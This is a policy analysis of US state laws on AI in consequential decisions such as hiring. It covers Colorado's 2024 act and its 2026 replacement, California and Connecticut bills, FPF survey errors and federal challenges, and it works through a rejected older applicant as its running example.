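If software advances 80 of 200 men (40 percent) and 45 of 150 women (30 percent), the impact ratio for women is 30 divided by 40, or 0.75. The "four-fifths" guideline in US employment law treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning of disparate impact. If three more women advanced, their rate would be 32 percent and the ratio exactly 0.8. The city requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum, so a ratio of 0.75 would not break its law.

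Rice and colleagues reported criticism that the city's measures were potentially unreliable and might diverge from standards such as the four-fifths rule. The objection is hard to follow for tools that select people, because the city's ratio is the same calculation as the rule's. It is stronger for tools that give scores, because the audit can compare how often each group scores well, which may differ from how often employers hire its members.

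A larger problem is that the audit does not have to consider age. It must compare applicants by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of these, but software that marked down everyone over fifty could still have perfect ratios in every required category.

Colorado avoided fixed measures and let deployers choose how to test for bias. Civil society groups feared that this gave firms too much freedom to declare their own systems fair. The employer in the example could report that men and women had similar average scores and omit that fewer women advanced. Outsiders would have had trouble checking, because the act exempted assessments from the state's open records law even after the attorney general obtained them. A better rule might require a few standard figures and let the firm add others that suit its system. Rice and colleagues more modestly recommended that lawmakers build the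 capacity to oversee a growing audit industry.

### What a rejected applicant could do

The employer might reject a 54-year-old applicant after the software gives her a low score. Under Colorado's act, the employer would have had to tell her before the decision that it was using the software, what the software was for and whom to contact. AB 2930 would have required more detail, including which personal characteristics the software measured, how they affected the decision and a summary of the latest impact assessment.

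After rejecting her, the Colorado employer would have had to tell her the main reasons for the decision, how much the software had contributed to it, what kinds of data the software had used and where the data came from. If the software had recorded her sixteen years of experience as six, she could have corrected the error. The act did not require the employer to reconsider its decision after a correction, so she would also have needed to appeal. A person would then have reviewed the decision if technically feasible. The act set no deadline for this, whereas SB 2 gave deployers 45 days to respond to requests. The employer did not have to keep the job open because of a correction or an appeal.

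The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act set a precedent by requiring an employer that rejects someone because of a credit report to name the agency that supplied it, and by letting the applicant dispute errors with that agency. But the agency did not make the decision and cannot explain it. Colorado went further by requiring the firm that used the AI system to give reasons for its decision.

These rights work better against mistakes than against discrimination. If hiring software marks down everyone over fifty, an older applicant whose data are accurate has nothing to correct. The employer's explanation covers only her own case, so she can't notice the pattern without knowing how younger applicants fared.

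Some bills gave people a right to opt out before a decision instead of a right to appeal it afterwards. AB 2930 would have let a job applicant ask for another selection process, but only if the employer would otherwise decide solely on the tool's output and an alternative was technically feasible. An employer could therefore have refused if its recruiter also weighed references. California's draft privacy rules would have given people a broader right to opt out, with some exceptions.

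Rice and colleagues found that most state frameworks offered either a right to appeal or a right to opt out. Colorado's act created a right to appeal and required deployers to mention any right to opt out of profiling under the state's existing privacy law. That law does not cover job applicants, so the woman in the example could only have appealed. An appeal would let her see the result before deciding whether to object, but the employer may already have hired someone else. An opt-out could spare her a biased score, but she would have to request it without knowing whether the software would hurt her chances, and she might worry about seeming difficult.

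### Enforcement and private lawsuits

Most of the bills gave enforcement to the state attorney general alone. In Colorado, a violation would have counted as an unfair trade practice, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to Siegal and Garcia. AB 2930 would have let California's Civil Rights Department enforce it too. CBIA's *Committee Approves Amended Artificial Intelligence Bill* reports that a Connecticut committee gave enforcement powers to the consumer protection department and the human rights commission in a bill that had relied on the attorney general alone. The Senate later passed a version that returned enforcement to the attorney general.

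The bills also gave firms chances to fix violations. Under AB 2930's right to cure, a firm had 45 days to fix a violation after the regulator notified it. If the firm did so and swore that it had, the regulator could not seek a court order against it. An affirmative defense, by contrast, requires the firm to find the problem itself.

Rice and colleagues made a significant mistake about this defense. They reported that under both the Colorado and Connecticut frameworks a developer had to cure the violation within 30 days and provide notice and evidence of the cure. The Colorado act requires the firm to discover the violation through feedback it has encouraged, adversarial testing or an internal review, and to cure it, but sets no deadline. The defense is also open to deployers, whom the survey left out. The 30-day limit does not appear in Rice's summary of SB 2 either, or in the July brief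 on Colorado, which the same three people wrote. An employer that relied on the survey might have assumed that a fix on the fortieth day came too late. The attorney general could have added a deadline, since the act allowed the office to write rules for the defense.

The survey also presents two risk management standards as alternatives, one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology and one from the International Organization for Standardization. But Colorado's text joins them with "and" when it sets out the defense. A firm that followed only one would have had to argue that it qualified under another clause, which accepts other recognized frameworks if they are at least as strict as the act.

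Colorado's act requires developers to disclose any known or foreseeable risk of discrimination to the attorney general only after they learn that their system has caused discrimination or probably has. Rice and colleagues also made an error here by describing the duty without this condition.

The biggest dispute was over private lawsuits. Consumer and civil rights groups considered them crucial for holding companies accountable, but industry feared excessive litigation. Most legislators were reluctant to allow them. Rice and colleagues noted possible compromises, such as requiring proof of injury, giving firms time to fix violations before they can be sued, or letting the right to sue expire after a set period.

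Colorado's act allowed no private suits for violations. If the employer never explained its decision, the applicant could complain to the attorney general, who might not take up her case. She could still sue for age discrimination under existing law. The July brief left open whether she could use what the employer had disclosed under the act as evidence. The act did not forbid it, although an employer might cite a clause stating that the act provides no basis for private suits under "any other law."

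Another question in the brief was whether the attorney general could bring two discrimination claims over the same conduct, one under the act and one under civil rights law. Connecticut's SB 2 partly addressed this by barring the attorney general from pursuing a claim that the human rights commission was already bringing. Colorado's act had no such rule. Its 2026 replacement also creates no new private right of action, according to IRMI, an insurance publisher.

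## What happened to the bills and the report's trends, late 2024 to December 2026

AB 2930 had already failed when Rice and colleagues' survey came out. California legislators narrowed it to employment decisions in August 2024, but the Senate did not hold a final vote before the session ended on August 31. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two other leading bills, SB 942 on tools for detecting AI-generated content and AB 2013 on training data, but vetoed a third, SB 1047 on frontier models. In his veto message, he objected that SB 1047 did not account for whether anyone used a model in high-risk settings or for critical decisions, the kind of decisions AB 2930 would have covered.

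Newsom then convened a group of experts on frontier models, and in 2025 he signed a lighter law, SB 53. In *The State of State AI*, FPF's survey of that year's bills, Gluck, Do and Rice (2025) point out that SB 53 omits SB 1047's third-party audits and its requirement that developers be able to shut a model down completely.

In October 2024, Francis, Beth Do and Stacey Gray wrote an FPF post about another California law, AB 1008, which was also signed in September. It provides that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats," including AI systems that can output it. The post discussed whether AI models contain personal information. A language model consists of numerical weights, and Hamburg's data protection authority had argued that summer that storing a model does not amount to storing personal data. Californians can ask a business to delete information about them, so if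 the weights count as personal information, the business might have to alter the model as well as its databases.

### The framework in 2025

Virginia came closest to following Colorado. Its legislature passed HB 2094, a successor to HB 747, but Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it in March 2025. He called the bill "burdensome" to industry, according to *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026), an advisory by the law firm Arnold & Porter. Opponents of such bills often compared them to the European Union's AI Act. According to Gluck and colleagues, civil society groups answered that the state bills shared some definitions and structure with the European law but were much narrower.

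Texas did pass a law, HB 149, after legislators changed its central rule so that a discrimination claim requires proof of intent as well as a harmful outcome. If résumé software marked down applicants over fifty but nobody intended it, the employer would not be liable under this law, however large the gap. Polis had asked Colorado to consider the same focus on intent. Texas dropped most of the duty in the Colorado model but kept much of the protection that companies had needed because of it, including a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care and an affirmative defense for firms that fix a violation and follow a recognized risk framework.

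In Connecticut, SB 2 failed for a second time. The 2025 bill began as another framework for high-risk AI, and the Senate passed a much shorter version mainly about transparency. Connecticut did enact SB 1295, which extended the state's privacy law to more automated decisions.

Colorado's legislators could not agree on amendments in their 2025 regular session. Polis called a special session in August, but the new proposals stalled too. Days before the session ended, Rodriguez proposed instead to delay the act from February 1 to June 30, 2026.

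Two narrower laws from the 2024 survey lasted longer. Illinois's HB 3773, on employment, took effect on January 1, 2026. Utah kept its generative AI law but narrowed the duty to disclose, so that it mainly covers conversations people might rely on for significant financial, legal or medical decisions.

### FPF's second count

FPF's 2025 survey, which Francis did not co-author, covers 210 bills in 42 states. Gluck and colleagues concluded that lawmakers had moved from broad frameworks toward narrower laws that mostly required disclosure. No state enacted a new standalone law on high-risk AI that year. Bills of that kind made up about 11 percent of the total, and 19 of them never got past introduction. Legislatures passed five chatbot bills, compared with none signed in 2024.

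Gluck and colleagues reported that 20 of the 210 bills, about 9 percent, were "enacted." They counted a bill as enacted once both chambers had passed it, and nine of the 20 were still waiting for a governor's decision. Newsom later vetoed at least two of those nine, SB 7 on AI in employment and AB 1064 on children's use of chatbots. The 20 also exclude laws that deal only with government use of AI, but the 210 include bills on government use, which were about 30 percent of the total. Leaving those bills out of the total would raise the rate to nearly 14 percent. The survey's introduction says that most of the enacted bills concerned government use or state investment, which contradicts its endnote.

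In its 2024 slides, FPF counted about 112 relevant bills in about 33 states, 17 of which were enacted. The apparent near-doubling of activity by 2025 and the apparent fall in the success rate from 15 percent to 9 are unreliable, because FPF never published the full list of bills behind the 2024 figures and used an unusual definition of "enacted" for the 2025 ones. The 2025 survey also excluded whole subjects, such as elections and criminal law, and did so inconsistently. Its introduction lists task forces among the exclusions, but a chart assigns them 7.5 percent of the bills.

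The categories changed too. In 2024, the main category was consequential decisions in general, and bills on a single sector appeared in a box. The 2025 survey puts both into a "use or context-specific" category, along with health care and employment. Colorado's approach was not thriving, even though that category accounts for over 40 percent of the bills with direct duties for industry. A closer match to that approach is the subcategory for high-risk AI, which has about two dozen bills. In 2024, at least 17 bills used the relevant terms, according to a footnote in that year's survey.

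Legislators therefore seem to have kept introducing these bills. They had enacted only one broad version in 2024, so a fall from one to none is weak evidence of a trend. The changes to the Texas and Connecticut bills are better evidence, because lawmakers in both states removed the same kinds of duties to win votes. Gluck and colleagues also found Colorado's terms in laws that did pass, including a Montana law on critical infrastructure.

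### Did other states copy SB 2?

*Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2025), a study by Brown University and the American Civil Liberties Union, compared the wording of 1,804 state and federal bills introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025. The researchers' software split each bill into sentences and checked them against three model bills: Workday's, one by the Lawyers' Committee, and one by the American Legislative Exchange Council, which drafts model laws for state legislators. It scored each pair of sentences by how many insertions and deletions would turn one into the other. A bill counted as "highly similar" to a model if at least ten of the model's sentences had a match of 80 percent or more.

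By that standard, nine bills resembled Workday's: three from 2023, five from 2024 and one from early 2025. They came from Illinois, California, New York, Washington, Oklahoma and Rhode Island. None came from Colorado, Virginia or Vermont, though the Communications Workers of America lists all three as having "Workday Bills." The union's list is from 2026 and may include later bills, but the result supports treating the Colorado and California texts as separate families.

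Connecticut's SB 2 also fell below the threshold, although The Record had found passages in it that closely resembled Workday's draft. This may be because Pham and colleagues used only the latest version of each bill. The version of SB 2 that the Senate passed had "substantial factor" in place of "controlling factor," the phrase most associated with Workday.

The study cannot show how many states copied SB 2, because SB 2 was not one of the three models. The researchers also grouped bills by words that tend to occur together, which provides indirect evidence. One group's most typical words were "risk," "high," "deployer" and "developer," while another's included "decision," "automate," "tool" and "employer." These groups roughly match the two families, and the first includes 2025 bills from Georgia, Maryland and Iowa. SB 2's vocabulary had therefore spread, but legislators can share a vocabulary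 without copying sentences. Running the same comparison with SB 2 as a fourth model would show how many states copied it.

### Colorado's replacement law

The delay gave opponents of the Colorado AI Act time to go to court. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged it on constitutional grounds, and the US Justice Department announced on April 24, 2026 that it was intervening on the company's side. Three days later a federal court blocked enforcement. Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, calls the order a temporary restraining order. Arnold & Porter calls it a stay and explains that the court granted it because the legislature was likely to replace the act. The court did not decide whether the act was constitutional.

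A working group that Polis had convened in 2025 negotiated the replacement, SB 26-189. The group included technology companies, consumer advocates, hospitals and school districts. Rodriguez was again a sponsor, and Polis signed the bill in mid-May 2026. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* reports that the bill had broad support from both parties. FPF's 2024 supplement had listed six measures under consequential decisions in general. Only Colorado's had become law, and SB 26-189 replaced it before it could take effect.

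The table is based on Arnold & Porter's comparison of the two laws. Its details of the new law come from Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, a column for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

| | Colorado AI Act (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Technology covered | AI systems that make a consequential decision or are a substantial factor in it | Technology that processes personal data and materially influences a consequential decision |
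| Discrimination | Duty of care | Existing discrimination law |
| Risk management program and impact assessment | Required, with an exemption for some small deployers | Not required |
| Notice before the decision | Required, with details of the system's purpose | Required, but a prominent public notice can be enough |
| After an adverse decision | Main reasons, the system's contribution, and the data used | Plain-language description, including the technology's role |
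| Correction | Incorrect personal data | Factual errors, but not scores, opinions or predictions |
| Human review | Through an appeal, if technically feasible | Review and reconsideration on request |
| Right to cure | None | 60 days, except for knowing or repeated violations |

The new law is broader than the old one in one respect. It applies to automated decision-making technology (ADMT), which does not have to "infer" anything, so even a simple keyword-scoring program could count. The law has no exemption for small firms, but it drops the assessments from which the old act exempted them. It no longer covers legal services, and it excludes uses such as advertising and spreadsheets that need human analysis. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* expressly includes job applicants who live in the state.

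Much now depends on the words "materially influence." According to Zweifel-Keegan, the output must be more than a minimal factor in the decision and must affect the outcome. Under the old test, it was enough that the output assisted in the decision and *could* alter its outcome. A recruiter who weighs a score along with experience would probably still be covered. But if she says she would have rejected the applicant anyway, the employer can argue that the score had no effect, and the applicant would find that hard to disprove.

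The 54-year-old applicant from the earlier example would keep most of her individual rights. She could correct the error in her years of experience and ask a person to reconsider the rejection, but she could not correct the score. More seriously, the employer would no longer have to check whether its software scored older applicants lower as a group, which was the purpose of the repealed assessments.

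SB 26-189 leaves discrimination to existing civil rights law, much as two technology trade groups had urged in 2024. It divides fault between developer and deployer according to each one's responsibility. A developer is not liable if an employer uses its product in an unintended way, but neither company can use a contract to pass on the cost of its own discrimination.

The law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. The Colorado Attorney General's office must adopt rules before then, according to its *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. The office published a first draft on August 11, 2026. In it, the office offered two possible standards for when an output is more than a minimal factor in a decision, and asked when the state should presume that an output had influenced a decision, according to Law Week Colorado's *Colorado AG issues notice of public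 hearing on AI, chatbots*.

Business and consumer groups criticized a revised draft from opposite sides at the time of a hearing on October 26. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) argued that the presumption went beyond the statute and asked for at least twelve months to comply after the final rules. The attorney general's office had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, and Crenshaw noted that this promise was not binding. EPIC, a privacy group, welcomed the draft as a positive step but testified that many of its rules would let deployers keep avoiding responsibility. This was largely the same dispute as the one over "substantial factor" in 2024.

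No final rules appear to have come out by early December. The law firm Davis Polk says the start date depends on the rules being finished, but the attorney general's office gives the date without that condition.

### California's rules and Connecticut's act

California's privacy agency finished its rules on automated decision-making technology in 2025, and businesses must comply with them from January 1, 2027. Rice and colleagues had used an early draft as their example of the loosest threshold, "facilitating" a decision. The final threshold is close to the strictest, because the rules cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A business meets that threshold when it uses the technology's output without human involvement.

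Under the rules, that involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, analyzes it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A recruiter who approves every rejection without reading the résumés would not meet this test, so the rules would cover the employer. This addresses the main objection that civil rights groups had raised to "controlling factor." But if the recruiter properly weighs the score along with the applicant's experience, the rules would not cover the employer, though Colorado's law probably would.

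Covered businesses in California have to do more than those in Colorado. They must give a detailed notice and offer either a way to opt out or an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. They don't have to offer either option for hiring tools that only assess a person's ability to do the job and do not unlawfully discriminate. The rules apply only to businesses covered by the state's privacy law, such as those with annual revenue above roughly $28 million.

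After two failures with SB 2, Connecticut passed a different bill in 2026. SB 5, now Public Act 26-15, covers AI in employment decisions but not in decisions about loans, housing or health care. Arnold & Porter reports that it amends the state's anti-discrimination statute so that employers cannot cite their use of automated technology as a defense. However, a court may treat testing for bias as a mitigating factor.

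An employer that carefully tested its résumé software could therefore benefit in an ordinary discrimination case. The incentive is modest because the employer may still be liable. But it rewards a useful precaution and leaves civil rights standards in place. The act also regulates chatbots, requires markers on AI-generated media and protects whistleblowers at companies that develop frontier models.

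### Federal challenges

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that criticized state laws on algorithmic discrimination and mentioned Colorado's. It directed the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when federal law overrides state rules that make companies alter truthful AI outputs. An executive order cannot itself repeal a state law, so the order's effect depends on what courts and agencies do.

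The FTC published its proposed statement on July 1, 2026. The commission argued that a state law might conflict with Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair and deceptive business practices, by pressuring developers to make their systems less accurate for ideological reasons. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, noted that the main example was the Colorado act, which the state had already repealed. The FTC added that the replacement "poses many of the same concerns," because its liability provisions could still lead developers to change their models' outputs.

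The argument is much weaker against SB 26-189. The replacement imposes no duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and its liability provisions rely on civil rights law that already applied to employers. If the prospect of a discrimination claim were enough to create a conflict, older laws that have nothing to do with AI would be in conflict too. The argument also assumes that the original output is accurate, but a vendor that stops its software from marking down everyone over fifty may be correcting an error.

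In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) objected on free speech grounds that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth." The FTC took comments until July 31 and appears not to have issued a final statement by early December. Arnold & Porter advised companies to prepare for Colorado's January start date anyway, and suggested that developers keep records showing a legitimate reason for any change to a model's outputs.
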